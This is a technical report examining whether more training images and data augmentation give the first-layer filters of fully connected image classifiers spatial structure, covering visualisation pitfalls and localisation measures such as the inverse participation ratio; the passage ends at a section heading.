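# Do more training images and data augmentation give the first-layer filters of image networks spatial structure?

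## First-layer filters and why their spatial structure is not built in

A neural network that classifies images takes in the colour values of the pixels and outputs a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Only the first layer works directly on the pixels, and each of its units has a number, called a weight, for every pixel value it receives. A unit's weights, arranged in the same layout as the pixels, form a small picture called its first-layer filter.

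In many trained networks these pictures show something recognisable, such as an edge at some angle, a set of stripes or a blob of colour. A convolutional network (CNN), which is designed for images, has part of this spatial structure built in. A fully connected network, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), has none of it built in and its filters start out as noise, so any structure they show later needs an explanation.

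### A weighted sum of pixels

Take a colour image 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. Written out as one long list, it is a vector x of 12,288 numbers. A first-layer unit multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₂₈₈x₁₂₂₈₈ + b

Here b is a constant specific to the unit. The unit then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to z, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. In an MLP, every first-layer unit does this with the whole list.

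Since there is one weight per pixel value, we can reshape the list of weights into a 64 × 64 picture. This picture shows the input that its unit responds to most strongly. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, a university lecture, derive this from the geometry of the weighted sum: among all images of a given overall magnitude, the sum is largest for the image that is a positive multiple of the weights. They add that what a strong response means for the classification depends on how the unit connects to the output layer.

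The weights begin as independent random numbers. In each step of training by gradient descent, the algorithm runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the class scores are. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the first layer of an MLP, the weight wᵢ affects the loss only through the product wᵢxᵢ, so for a single image the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is δxᵢ, where δ is the same number for every pixel. Plain gradient descent therefore repeatedly adds positive or negative scaled copies of the training images to the filter, and the finished filter is the initial noise plus a weighted sum of those images. More elaborate algorithms distort these copies but still compute their updates from the training images.

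### A convolution written as a matrix

The weights of a whole layer make up a matrix W, with one row per unit, and the layer computes Wx. In an MLP every entry of W is free. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each stop. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, show that this too is a matrix multiplication, only with a very particular matrix. Their example is a greyscale image two pixels high and three wide, with x₁, x₂, x₃ in the top row and x₄, x₅, x₆ in the bottom row. A 2 × 2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄ fits into it at two positions:

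| Position of the filter | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ | 0 |
| Right | 0 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ |

The zeros make each unit local, so its response depends only on the pixels in its patch. The repetition makes the units share their weights, so the same pattern gets the same response wherever it occurs. Only four free numbers determine the twelve entries. In a more realistic example, a 3 × 3 filter has 3,844 positions on a 64 × 64 greyscale image, so the matrix has about 15.7 million entries. Only about 0.2% of them can differ from zero, and those take nine distinct values.

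For the six-pixel image, an MLP with two first-layer units has a weight matrix of the same shape, and its twelve weights could take the values in the table. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) notes that a wide enough fully connected network can simulate any CNN if training sets the superfluous weights to zero and makes the right ones equal. But the MLP's twelve weights start as unrelated random numbers, and the loss counts only classification errors, so it doesn't reward zeros or equal weights.

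An MLP can represent a convolution, but it may not learn one from training. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) look for local filters, weights shared by several units, and filter positions that together tile the image. They observe that fully connected networks trained on classification had so far developed none of these features without tailor-made additions to the training, and then present an artificial dataset that produces all three.

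Researchers call the preferences that a network and its training procedure have before any data arrive its *inductive bias*. Li and colleagues used a toy task to show how lacking a spatial bias increases the number of training examples needed. Each image is a row of d pixels, joined at the ends to form a ring, and all but two are black. In one class the two white pixels are neighbours; in the other, one black pixel separates them. A two-layer CNN can learn the rule from a handful of examples, however long the row. Any learning method that treats all orderings of the pixels alike needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. Knowing that pixels 4 and 5 are neighbours doesn't help such a method tell whether pixels 80 and 81 are, so it has to learn which pixels are neighbours piece by piece.

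### Shuffling the pixels

Suppose we apply one random reordering of the pixels to every image, in both training and testing. The images would look like static to a person. We train an MLP on them, then move each filter's weights back to the original positions of their pixels. How would these filters differ from those of an MLP trained on the ordinary images?

They would not differ, except by the luck of the random start. Write the reordering as a matrix P, so that x becomes Px. Reversing a reordering is the same as multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ, hence

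Wx = (WPᵀ)(Px)

If we shuffle the columns of the weight matrix in the same way as the pixels, the layer's output stays the same. Suppose one training run starts from the weights W₀ and uses the ordinary images, while another starts from W₀Pᵀ and uses the shuffled ones, with the same later layers and order of batches. Both networks give the same outputs and make the same errors, so their first layers receive the same updates, apart from the order of the columns. This holds at every step, so the two sets of filters are identical once the shuffle is undone at the end of training.

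The second run's specially prepared start, W₀Pᵀ, does not matter if the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, because W₀Pᵀ is then exactly as probable as W₀.

Li and colleagues give a rigorous version of this argument, which requires that the initial weights of the first layer be independent and identically distributed and that the training algorithm treat every pixel by the same rule. Stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) meets the second condition, with or without momentum, and so do the adaptive methods Adam and AdaGrad. Lion, the optimiser that Bachmann and colleagues used, is not on the list, but it also updates each weight by one common rule from that weight's own gradients, so the argument carries over. With plain gradient descent from Gaussian random weights, the network would learn equally well after any rotation of pixel space,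 not only after a reordering of the pixels. Adam lacks this stronger property, so it could in principle favour filters with a few large weights, but it cannot favour filters whose large weights lie side by side.

So any *spatial structure* in an MLP's filters, meaning any dependence of the weights on where the pixels lie, must come from the training data. "Data" here means the images as they reach the network, because most training pipelines first apply *data augmentation*, which replaces the images with randomly changed copies. Bachmann and colleagues used random crops, random flips, and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. Crops and flips move pixels according to their place in the grid, so they add information about the grid to the training data beyond what the original images contain. The thought experiment therefore works only if the pixels are shuffled after cropping. MixUp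 adds no such information, because it averages two images pixel by pixel, which doesn't depend on the order of the pixels.

A CNN fails the test. Suppose the shuffle swaps the first and last pixels of the six-pixel image. For the layer to compute the same outputs as before, the top row of the matrix would have to be 0, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, f₁. No 2 × 2 filter produces this row unless f₁ is zero, because the layer has no connection from the left position to the sixth pixel.

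Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the comparison. His CNN followed a well-known deep design, VGG16, and his MLP consisted of that network's final, fully connected layers. He trained both without augmentation on three datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. The best accuracies on test images were these:

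| Dataset | CNN, ordinary | CNN, shuffled | MLP, ordinary | MLP, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling the pixels barely changed the MLP's overall results, as the argument implies. Its accuracy on individual CIFAR-10 classes changed by up to seven percentage points, which is consistent with the argument because only the distribution of outcomes should stay the same, and individual trained networks can still differ. The CNN lost more accuracy on more complex images, and on shuffled images it was less accurate than the MLP in every case. On CIFAR-10 it still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, because shuffling preserves the differences between the classes. In a further experiment, Ivan swapped pixels only within a limited distance, and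 the CNN's accuracy fell as that distance grew until it reached the level of the full shuffle.

Ivan measured accuracy and did not compare filters. However, a CNN designed with 3 × 3 filters has 3 × 3 filters even when trained on static, so their locality is not evidence about the images. Local filters in an MLP would be evidence, because its design does not require them.

### Networks that work on patches

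Two newer designs fall between these extremes. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with one shared linear layer, and adds a marker for the patch's position. It then mixes information between patches by self-attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the content. The MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) uses no attention and instead alternates between small MLPs that work within each patch and others that work across patches. Despite its name, it is not an MLP in the sense used here.

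The Mixer divides an image into patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer is fully connected within each patch, so the Mixer learns equally well if the pixels of every patch are shuffled in the same way. It also learns equally well if whole patches are rearranged, as long as the rearrangement is the same for every image. Shuffling pixels between patches harms learning. The design therefore fixes which pixels are grouped together and applies the same filters to every patch, but training determines the pattern within each filter. Bachmann and colleagues think patches and shared weights add substantial inductive bias, and chose the plain MLP because it has neither.

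### Edge-like filters before 2023

Interest in such pictures began in neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel had studied the receptive fields of cells in the visual system. A cell's receptive field is the region, and the pattern of light within it, to which the cell responds. According to Ingrosso and Goldt, Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that a *sparse coding* algorithm, which learns to describe unlabelled images with as few active units as possible, developed local filters similar to the receptive fields of the primary visual cortex. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the CNN now known as AlexNet, whose first layer learned oriented edges, stripes and blobs of colour.

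Neither case settles what an ordinary classifier does on its own. Olshausen and Field's algorithm explicitly required sparseness, and AlexNet's filters were local by design, so training determined only the patterns inside them.

The MLP has neither aid, so it needs many images to make up for them. AlexNet's training set, ImageNet-1k, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million in 21,000 classes. Bachmann and colleagues trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, with roughly 12 million images in 11,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They reported that the first-layer filters became more structured and more local as the training set grew, but stayed largely structureless without augmentation.

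That report raises two questions. When an MLP starts from independent random weights and learns to classify images, do its first-layer filters gain more spatial structure as the number of different training images increases? And does data augmentation produce structure that more unaugmented images would not?

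## How first-layer weights are turned into pictures

Bachmann and colleagues answered both questions by looking at a few grids of small pictures. Each picture is a simplified version of a filter, so what a viewer sees depends on both the weights and the simplification.

### From a weight matrix to a grid

The procedure is short for greyscale images. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, trains an MLP with 40 first-layer units on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. It stores the first-layer weights as a matrix with 784 rows, one per pixel, and 40 columns, one per unit. To draw a unit's filter, it splits that unit's column into 28 rows of 28 numbers and shows each number as a shade of grey.

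Some of the noise in such a picture comes from pixels near the border of the digit images, many of which are always black and have the value zero. The gradient for a weight is δxᵢ, so the weights on these pixels receive no updates from the images and stay close to their random starting values.

Colour images have three weights per pixel, and a single shade of grey cannot show all three. The recipe in the appendix of *Scaling MLPs* deals with this as follows:

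1. Start with the first layer's weight matrix, which has 3wh rows and m columns, where w and h are the width and height of the images and m is the number of units. At 64 × 64 pixels, each column holds 12,288 weights.
2. Reshape the matrix to w × h × 3 × m, so that every unit has a red, a green and a blue weight at every pixel.
3. At each pixel, keep only the largest of the three weights. This *channel maximum* leaves 4,096 numbers per filter.
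4. Show the first 25 filters in a 5 × 5 grid.

The reshaping has to match the order in which the program flattened the images. Bachmann and colleagues' published code lists all the red values, then all the green, then all the blue. If we cut a column of weights directly into 64 × 64 groups of three, most groups would contain three neighbouring weights of the same colour, and the picture would show nine miniature copies of the filter, each about 21 pixels wide. We must first cut the column into three 64 × 64 planes, one per colour, which we can then compare pixel by pixel.

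The same code subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Both numbers are the same at every position, so this step adds no spatial structure. The three standard deviations differ by only about 2%, so the red, green and blue weights can be compared directly.

### What the channel maximum hides

The channel maximum keeps only the largest of the three weights at each pixel and does not record which colour it came from. The table gives the red, green and blue weights in the left and right halves of three simple filters, and compares the maximum of the three weights with their mean and their norm, √(r² + g² + b²).

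| Filter | Left half | Right half | Maximum | Mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey edge | (+a, +a, +a) | (−a, −a, −a) | +a, −a | +a, −a | 1.73a, 1.73a |
| Red-green edge | (+a, −a, 0) | (−a, +a, 0) | +a, +a | 0, 0 | 1.41a, 1.41a |
| Negative red patch | (−a, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | −0.33a, 0 | a, 0 |

Taking the maximum leaves the grey edge unchanged. The red-green edge becomes a uniform surface, although its unit responds strongly to a boundary between red and green. The negative red patch disappears, although a positive one would show at full strength. A filter and its negative can therefore produce very different pictures, even though both are equally likely at random initialization.

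How much this matters depends on how much colour the filters contain. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) computed the principal components of 50,000 ImageNet images, cropped to the labelled objects and shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels. Principal components are directions in pixel space along which the images vary, chosen so that the variations are uncorrelated with each other. The leading component separates bright images from dark ones and accounts for about 24% of the variance. The component that separates orange from blue accounts for 3.3%, and the one for violet and green for 1.24%. Since gradient descent builds filters out of training images, we might expect an MLP's filters to be mostly grey, and the maximum handles grey patterns well.

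Bachmann and colleagues showed only channel maxima, however, so we can't tell from their pictures how many of an MLP's filters capture opposing colours or colour alone. Both kinds occur in convolutional networks. According to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), first-layer filters trained on colour images always include some with opposing colours. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), a version of AlexNet trained on colour images without human labels had first-layer filters that mostly captured colour alone.

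Taking the maximum also makes random filters, which have no structure, look too light on a grey scale with zero in the middle. If the three weights at a pixel are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their maximum averages 3σ/(2√π), or about +0.85σ. It is negative only when all three weights are negative, which happens at one pixel in eight. The published code uses the default linear layer of the PyTorch library, whose initial weights are uniformly distributed, and for these the average is +0.87σ.

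This shift shrinks as the three weights at a pixel become more alike. If the weights for each pair of colours have correlation ρ, the average shift is 0.85σ√(1 − ρ), which falls to 0.27σ when ρ is 0.9. So a set of pictures can get darker during training just because the filters are losing colour.

Faint patterns are harder to see in the maximum of the three colours than in their mean. If all three colours carry the same weak pattern plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, both the maximum and the mean keep the pattern at full strength, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.75σ in the maximum and 0.58σ in the mean. The pattern would have to be about 30% stronger to stand out equally well in the maximum.

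However, the channel maximum cannot create spatial structure if the weights have none. It works on each pixel separately, so if the weights at different pixels are independent draws from one distribution, the values in the picture are too. It can still misrepresent the kind of structure a filter has. For example, a filter might have weights (−a, 0, 0) outside one small spot and (+a, 0, 0) inside it. The maximum shows a bright spot on an empty background, so the filter looks local even though its weights are equally large in magnitude at every pixel.

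### Other ways to draw a filter

A filter can instead be drawn as a colour image, with zero as mid-grey and the three weights at each position as amounts of red, green and blue. Krizhevsky and colleagues showed AlexNet's filters this way. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that this works in the first layer because its input channels are the colours of the image, which is no longer true in later layers. A colour image keeps all 12,288 weights, so the red-green edge stays visible. Negative weights are harder to read, because a negative red weight appears as a dull cyan, much like positive green and blue weights. Alsallakh and colleagues drew principal components, which have the same problem, as two images each, one for the positive values and one for the negative values with their sign reversed. Filters can be drawn the same way.

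The channel mean is in effect a greyscale version of the filter. It keeps the sign of the weights and averages to zero over random filters, but it removes any pattern in which the colours cancel. The norm keeps only the overall size of the weights at each pixel. It shows where a filter's large weights lie, so it suits questions about localisation, but it makes even a black-and-white edge look uniform.

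*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a measure similar to the norm, the largest of the three absolute values. It applied this measure to the derivatives of a class score with respect to the pixels of one image, in order to find the object in that image. Only the size of the derivative matters for that purpose. Bachmann and colleagues kept the signs, so a grey edge remains an edge in their pictures.

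Other methods summarise many filters at once. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a study of trained convolutional filters, describes how to compute their principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. We write each filter as one row of a matrix, subtract the average filter from every row, and apply a singular-value decomposition. Every filter then equals the average filter plus a weighted sum of the components. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström et al. (2025) drew the first 16 components of the patch filters in vision transformers with built-in mirror symmetries, and found that two training methods led to visibly different filters.

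Principal components can bring out a pattern that many filters share but that is too faint to see in any one of them. However, they are poor evidence about whether filters are localised. Suppose an MLP's filters were all copies of one small spot, spread evenly over the image. The covariance between two weights would then depend only on the offset between their pixels, so the principal components would be waves spanning the whole image, apart from effects at the borders. The filters would look global even though each one was local. *As large as it gets* (2023) guards against this mistake by showing some original filters next to the components, for a CNN whose filters could have grown much larger than they did.

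Pictures of components should also be accompanied by the share of variance the components explain. For 1,024 random filters with 12,288 weights each, the leading component would explain about 0.16% of the variance, and the first 16 together less than 3%. If 16 attractive patterns explained little more than that, they would be poor evidence of what the typical filter looks like.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a related technique, approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. Weights can be positive or negative, so Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) use a "one-sided" variant in *Visualizing Weights* to draw filters in the later layers of CNNs, where each position can have hundreds of input channels. They reduce these channels to three factors and show the factors as red, green and blue, which no longer stand for colours in the image.

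A first-layer filter has only three channels, so Voss and colleagues advise drawing it as it is. NMF could still compress a set of filters into a few shared factors, but they point out that such factors can mix several distinct patterns and do not correspond to individual units. NMF, like principal component analysis, would also give each network its own factors, which makes networks harder to compare.

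### Contrast

However the weights are summarized, a program must choose which weight value to print as black and which as white. It can choose these values separately for each filter or use one scale for all of them.

Scaling each filter separately stretches it to full contrast. Alsallakh and colleagues did this with AlexNet's filters to bring out their colours. It hides how large the weights are, so a unit with tiny weights looks as vivid as one with large weights. It can also make noise seem to disappear. For example, 4,096 independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1 range from about −3.5 to +3.5, so the noise fills the whole scale from black to white. If a small spot with a value of 35 is added, the same noise takes up less than a fifth of the new range, and most of the picture turns an almost even grey. The filter then looks as if training had removed noise from its background,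 although the background hasn't changed.

A common scale lets readers compare the sizes of weights across filters, but filters with small weights may look blank. The scikit-learn example sets black at half the smallest weight in the whole layer and white at half the largest. Weights beyond these limits appear fully black or white, which leaves more contrast for the rest.

The scale also determines whether the positive shift of the channel maximum is visible. The shift is visible when zero is fixed at mid-grey, but not when the scale runs from a filter's smallest value to its largest, because adding a constant to every value then leaves the picture unchanged. The appendix of *Scaling MLPs* does not state which scale its pictures use, so how strong a filter looks in them is not good evidence of how large its weights are.

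### Which filters to show

The networks that Bachmann and colleagues published have 512 or 1,024 first-layer units, so a grid of 25 shows between 2% and 5% of the filters. The first 25 amount to a random sample because the numbering of the units is arbitrary. We could renumber them, along with their connections to the next layer, without changing what the network computes.

Such a sample can still miss a minority of structured filters. If 5% of a network's filters were structured, a random grid of 25 would have more than a one-in-four chance of containing none of them. If all 25 look like noise, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the network's filters are structured.

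Researchers also select or sort the filters they display. Ingrosso and Goldt showed a subset of the localised filters from a network with 200 units, so their figure shows what these filters look like but not how common they are. For another network, they sorted the filters by the position of their centres, which showed how the filters tile the image. Tolstikhin and colleagues sorted the units that mix information between patches so that slowly varying patterns tended to come first, and placed each unit next to the one closest to its negative. A viewer who looks only at the top of such a display will overestimate how smooth the units are.

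The surest option is to show every filter. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022), which presents a CNN that first cuts the image into patches, prints all the patch filters of two networks. Many resemble edges or blobs of colour, but some look like noise, and the paper warns against reading too much into them.

### Which conclusions survive a change of summary

Comparing two networks is more reliable than judging one alone. If the same procedure turns both sets of filters into pictures, with the same kind of scale and the same rule for choosing filters, the positive shift and the extra noise affect both, so a clear difference between the pictures must come from the weights. Bachmann and colleagues included the random starting weights in their series of training-set sizes, and showed the networks trained with and without augmentation side by side. Their finding that the filters differ in both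 cases would hold regardless of which of these summaries revealed it.

The comparison does not show what causes the difference. According to the scikit-learn page, for instance, longer training alone would make its MLP's weights look much smoother.

Their descriptions of individual networks depend more on how the pictures were made. They called the filters trained without augmentation largely structureless, but taking the maximum across channels could hide patterns made of opposing colours, and a sample of 25 filters could miss a structured minority. Colour images of all the filters would settle both points. They also called the filters trained on more images more localised, but the summary they used can make a filter look local when it isn't. The channel norm would show whether the weights outside the bright spots are small, and numerical measures could extend the check to every filter.

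Even an accurate picture of one network's filters may not show what a similar network's filters look like. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained two Mixers on the same 300 million images. The Mixer with patches of 32 × 32 pixels learned smooth, clearly structured patch filters, while most filters in the Mixer with 16 × 16 patches varied rapidly from pixel to pixel and had no clear structure. In *Patches Are All You Need?*, by contrast, filters for patches of 7 and 14 pixels looked much the same apart from their resolution.

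The colour check is currently possible only for the filters trained with augmentation. The networks that Bachmann and colleagues offer for download match the accuracies they reported for training with augmentation, so anyone can draw those filters in colour. Drawing the filters trained without augmentation in colour would probably require training a new network.

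## What counts as spatial structure and how it is measured

Bachmann and colleagues called their filters structured and localised after looking at 25 pictures per network. This report has so far used "spatial structure" broadly to cover several properties that can occur separately, so each needs its own measurement.

### Smooth, oriented, local and repeated filters

A filter is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar weights. It is oriented if the weights change faster in one direction than at right angles to it, as in an edge or a set of stripes. It is localised if its large weights are in one small region of the image. A set of filters tiles the image if similar localised filters recur at positions that together cover it.

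A filter can have some of these properties without the others. A wave that runs across the whole image is smooth and oriented but not local. A blurred class template, such as the average of many ship photographs, is smooth but spread over most of the image. A single bright pixel is as local as a filter can be but contains no pattern. Noise has none of the four properties, although a viewer may see shapes in it.

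In one of Ingrosso and Goldt's networks, about half the units developed local filters and the other half developed wave-like ones, all from the same training data. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) trained small networks on similar artificial data and obtained local filters with no preferred orientation, so a filter can be local without being edge-like.

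To measure a filter's smoothness, we multiply the weights of each pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, add up the products, and divide by twice the sum of the squared weights. This neighbour correlation is close to 1 for a smooth filter and close to 0 for noise. It is about −1 for a chessboard of alternating positive and negative weights, which is perfectly regular but not smooth. The energy profile, which records how strongly the filters respond to each principal component of the images, describes smoothness in finer detail.

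For orientation, let g be the difference between the weights to the right and left of a pixel, and h the difference between the weights below and above it. Image processing has a standard index built from these differences:

√((Σg² − Σh²)² + 4(Σgh)²) / (Σg² + Σh²)

It equals 1 for broad stripes at any angle and 0 for a round spot. For noise it is close to 0.

### The inverse participation ratio

The usual measure of localisation comes from physics, where it separates waves confined to a small region from waves that fill the available space. For a filter with D weights, the inverse participation ratio is

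IPR(w) = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

Raising weights to the fourth power emphasises large ones far more than squaring does, so the ratio is high when a few weights dominate. It ranges from 1/D, when all weights have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Doubling every weight or reversing all the signs does not change it. Its inverse is roughly the number of weights that contribute substantially to the filter.

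Take a greyscale filter of 64 × 64 pixels, which has 4,096 weights:

- In Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, w² averages σ² and w⁴ averages 3σ⁴. The IPR is therefore about 3/D, or 0.0007.
- In a wave across the whole image, the squared cosine averages 1/2 and its fourth power 3/8. The IPR is 1.5/D, or 0.0004.
- In an even patch of 8 × 8 pixels with weight a and zeros elsewhere, the IPR is 64a⁴/(64a²)² = 1/64, or 0.0156.

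The wave has a lower IPR than noise, so a low IPR does not mean that a filter lacks structure. A sum of many unrelated waves has about the same IPR as noise, because its weights follow a nearly Gaussian distribution.

The IPR of noise depends on how the weights are distributed. If their mean is zero, the IPR is their kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) divided by D. Gaussian weights have a kurtosis of 3, but Bachmann and colleagues' published code starts with uniformly distributed weights, which have a kurtosis of 1.8 and an IPR of 0.00044. This IPR could rise by two thirds during training just because the distribution of the weights became Gaussian, without large weights clustering anywhere.

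If we apply the formula to all 12,288 weights of a colour filter, a grey 8 × 8 patch scores 1/192 and a purely red one 1/64, although both occupy the same area. We can avoid this by first adding up the squared red, green and blue weights at each pixel to get the pixel's energy, e. The ratio Σe²/(Σe)² is then 1/64 for both patches, and about 0.0004 for Gaussian noise. This version also gives the lowest possible score, 1/4,096, to the misleading filter from the discussion of the channel maximum, whose red weights are +a inside a small spot and −a everywhere else, because all its pixels have the same energy.

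Real filters still contain some of their initial noise, which lowers the IPR. Suppose we add noise with standard deviation σ to the whole greyscale filter, and the patch has a weight of 3σ. A viewer would probably see the patch, but the IPR is only 0.00096 because the background has 63 times as many pixels and holds most of the total squared weight. That is a sixteenth of the value for the clean patch and about a third above the value for pure noise. The increase over pure noise is still clear, because the IPR of a noise filter this size typically varies by only about 0.00002.

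### Why a high IPR is not enough

If we scatter the 64 pixels of the patch at random over the image, the IPR stays at exactly 1/64 because the formula doesn't depend on the weights' positions. The IPR therefore measures how concentrated the weights are, but not whether they are close together in the image.

Shuffling the pixels of the training images only reorders the weights of a fully connected network (MLP), so the distribution of IPR values stays the same. A rise in the IPR during training therefore cannot show that the training images had a spatial order.

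Lufkin and colleagues describe a localised receptive field as one that responds to a contiguous region. Like Ingrosso and Goldt, they measure localisation with the IPR, which does not test contiguity. This matters little in their experiments, because both groups also plotted the filters, and the filters were either compact bumps or waves, which the IPR separates well. With photographs, a filter could also acquire a few large weights in unrelated places, and only a measure that includes distance would show that they are scattered.

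*Delocalization of wave packets in disordered nonlinear chains* (2009) notes that the participation number P, the inverse of the IPR, is insensitive to spatial correlations. It therefore combines P with the second moment m₂, the average squared distance from the centre, in a compactness index, which is P²/m₂ for sites along a line. For a long row of K sites, the index is about 12 when all the sites are equally excited and about 16/K² when only the two end sites are.

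In an image, P is an area, so the corresponding ratio is P/m₂. It is 6.1 for the 8 × 8 patch and about 0.09 for the same pixels scattered over the image, but it is also about 6 for a filter that fills the whole image evenly. The ratio depends on gaps in the filter but not on its size, so we need the IPR as well.

The weighted radius in *Uncovering potential effects of spontaneous waves on synaptic development* (2025), which models the developing visual system, measures size more directly. It is the average distance of a unit's connections from their centre, weighted by connection strength. The weights of an image classifier can be negative, so we would use the energies instead, scaled to add up to one. The table gives these measures for greyscale filters of 64 × 64 pixels. The wave has a period of 16 pixels, and a broad bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 16 pixels stands in for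 the class template.

| Filter | IPR | Neighbour correlation | Weighted radius (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.0007 | 0 | 24 |
| Wave across the image | 0.0004 | 0.95 | 24 |
| Blurred class template | 0.0006 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Single bright pixel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even 8 × 8 patch | 0.0156 | 0.88 | 3 |
| The same 64 pixels, scattered | 0.0156 | 0.02 | 24 |

No single measure in the table distinguishes all six filters. The IPR cannot separate the last two, the neighbour correlation is nearly the same for the wave and the template, and the radius is the same for noise and the wave. The radius is also misleading for a filter with two small spots on opposite sides of the image. The filter's centre lies in the empty space between the spots, so the radius is large even though each spot is compact.

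### Counting pairs of pixels

We can avoid choosing a centre by looking at the distances between pairs of pixels. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, did this for networks after removing most of their connections. They used iterative magnitude pruning: they trained an MLP, deleted the 30% of remaining weights in each layer closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and repeated the cycle. Each first-layer unit ends up with a mask m, which is 1 for every input still connected and 0 for the rest.

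For every displacement d, such as "three pixels right and one down", they counted the pairs of connected pixels that lie that far apart:

S(d) = Σ m(p) m(p + d)

The sum runs over all pixels p and, in their maps, also over all units of the layer. They counted pairs within one colour channel separately from pairs across channels, which shows whether a unit's red, green and blue connections lie close together.

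If the mask is an 8 × 8 patch, 56 pairs of pixels lie one step apart horizontally, and no pair lies more than seven steps apart in either direction. If we scatter the 64 pixels at random over a 64 × 64 image, we expect only about one pair of horizontal neighbours. The two masks have the same IPR but very different S(d).

Even a unit that keeps all its connections has more nearby pairs of connections than distant ones, because the image is finite. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, it has 4,032 pairs one pixel apart horizontally, but only 1,024 pairs 32 pixels apart both horizontally and vertically. Pellegrini and Biroli therefore compared their maps with those of randomly pruned units, and found that the counts fell much faster with distance for their localised units than for the randomly pruned ones. We could also divide each count by the number of pairs that fit in the image at that displacement.

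In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a number by computing S(d) separately for each unit, fitting a two-dimensional Gaussian to it, and reporting the Gaussian's horizontal standard deviation as the filter's width. They describe the fit as a simple approximation, and it was much better for the pruned masks than for random ones.

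For the 8 × 8 patch, the pair counts have a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels along each axis. For a unit connected to the entire 64 × 64 image, the standard deviation is 26 pixels, so even a filter with no locality has a finite width. These figures are √2 times the spread of the connected pixels because they measure distances between two pixels rather than from one pixel to the centre. This factor doesn't affect comparisons between networks.

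The map of S(d) also shows orientation. A mask made of vertical lines has more pairs along the vertical axis, which makes the fitted Gaussian taller than it is wide. A diagonal line gives equal horizontal and vertical widths, so we would miss its orientation unless the Gaussian could tilt.

### From masks to ordinary weights

Bachmann and colleagues did not prune their networks, so there are no masks to measure. One could instead treat the largest 1% of each filter's weights by magnitude as connected and count pairs as before. The cutoff is arbitrary, so the result should hold for several cutoffs. The resulting masks would probably look less local than those of Pellegrini and Biroli, who retrained their networks after every deletion. Redman and colleagues found noisier and less local masks when they did all the pruning in one step.

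The alternative is to replace the mask with the energy e of each pixel:

A(d) = Σ e(p) e(p + d) / (Σe)²

This needs no cutoff. The map's value at zero displacement, where every pixel is paired with itself, equals the colour version of the IPR. The information about distance is in the values at the other displacements.

In the earlier example of a faint patch with a weight of 3σ in a noisy filter, the IPR was about a third higher than for noise, but scattered weights of the same size would have raised it just as much. In the energy map, the value for horizontal neighbours is about 85% higher than expected after shuffling the pixels, and scattering the weights would remove this excess.

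A filter can have an excess at short distances without being local. The wave with a period of 16 pixels has bands of high energy every 8 pixels, so its energy map has an excess at short distances and again at every multiple of 8 pixels across the image. A local filter has an excess only at short distances. To distinguish the two, we need the whole map or a width, with the expected contribution of the noisy background subtracted first.

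If we multiplied the signed weights instead of the energies, the products would show whether the pattern repeats or changes sign. At a displacement of one pixel, they would give the neighbour correlation. This is useful for measuring smoothness but does not measure how much of the image the filter covers.

### The same filter in different places

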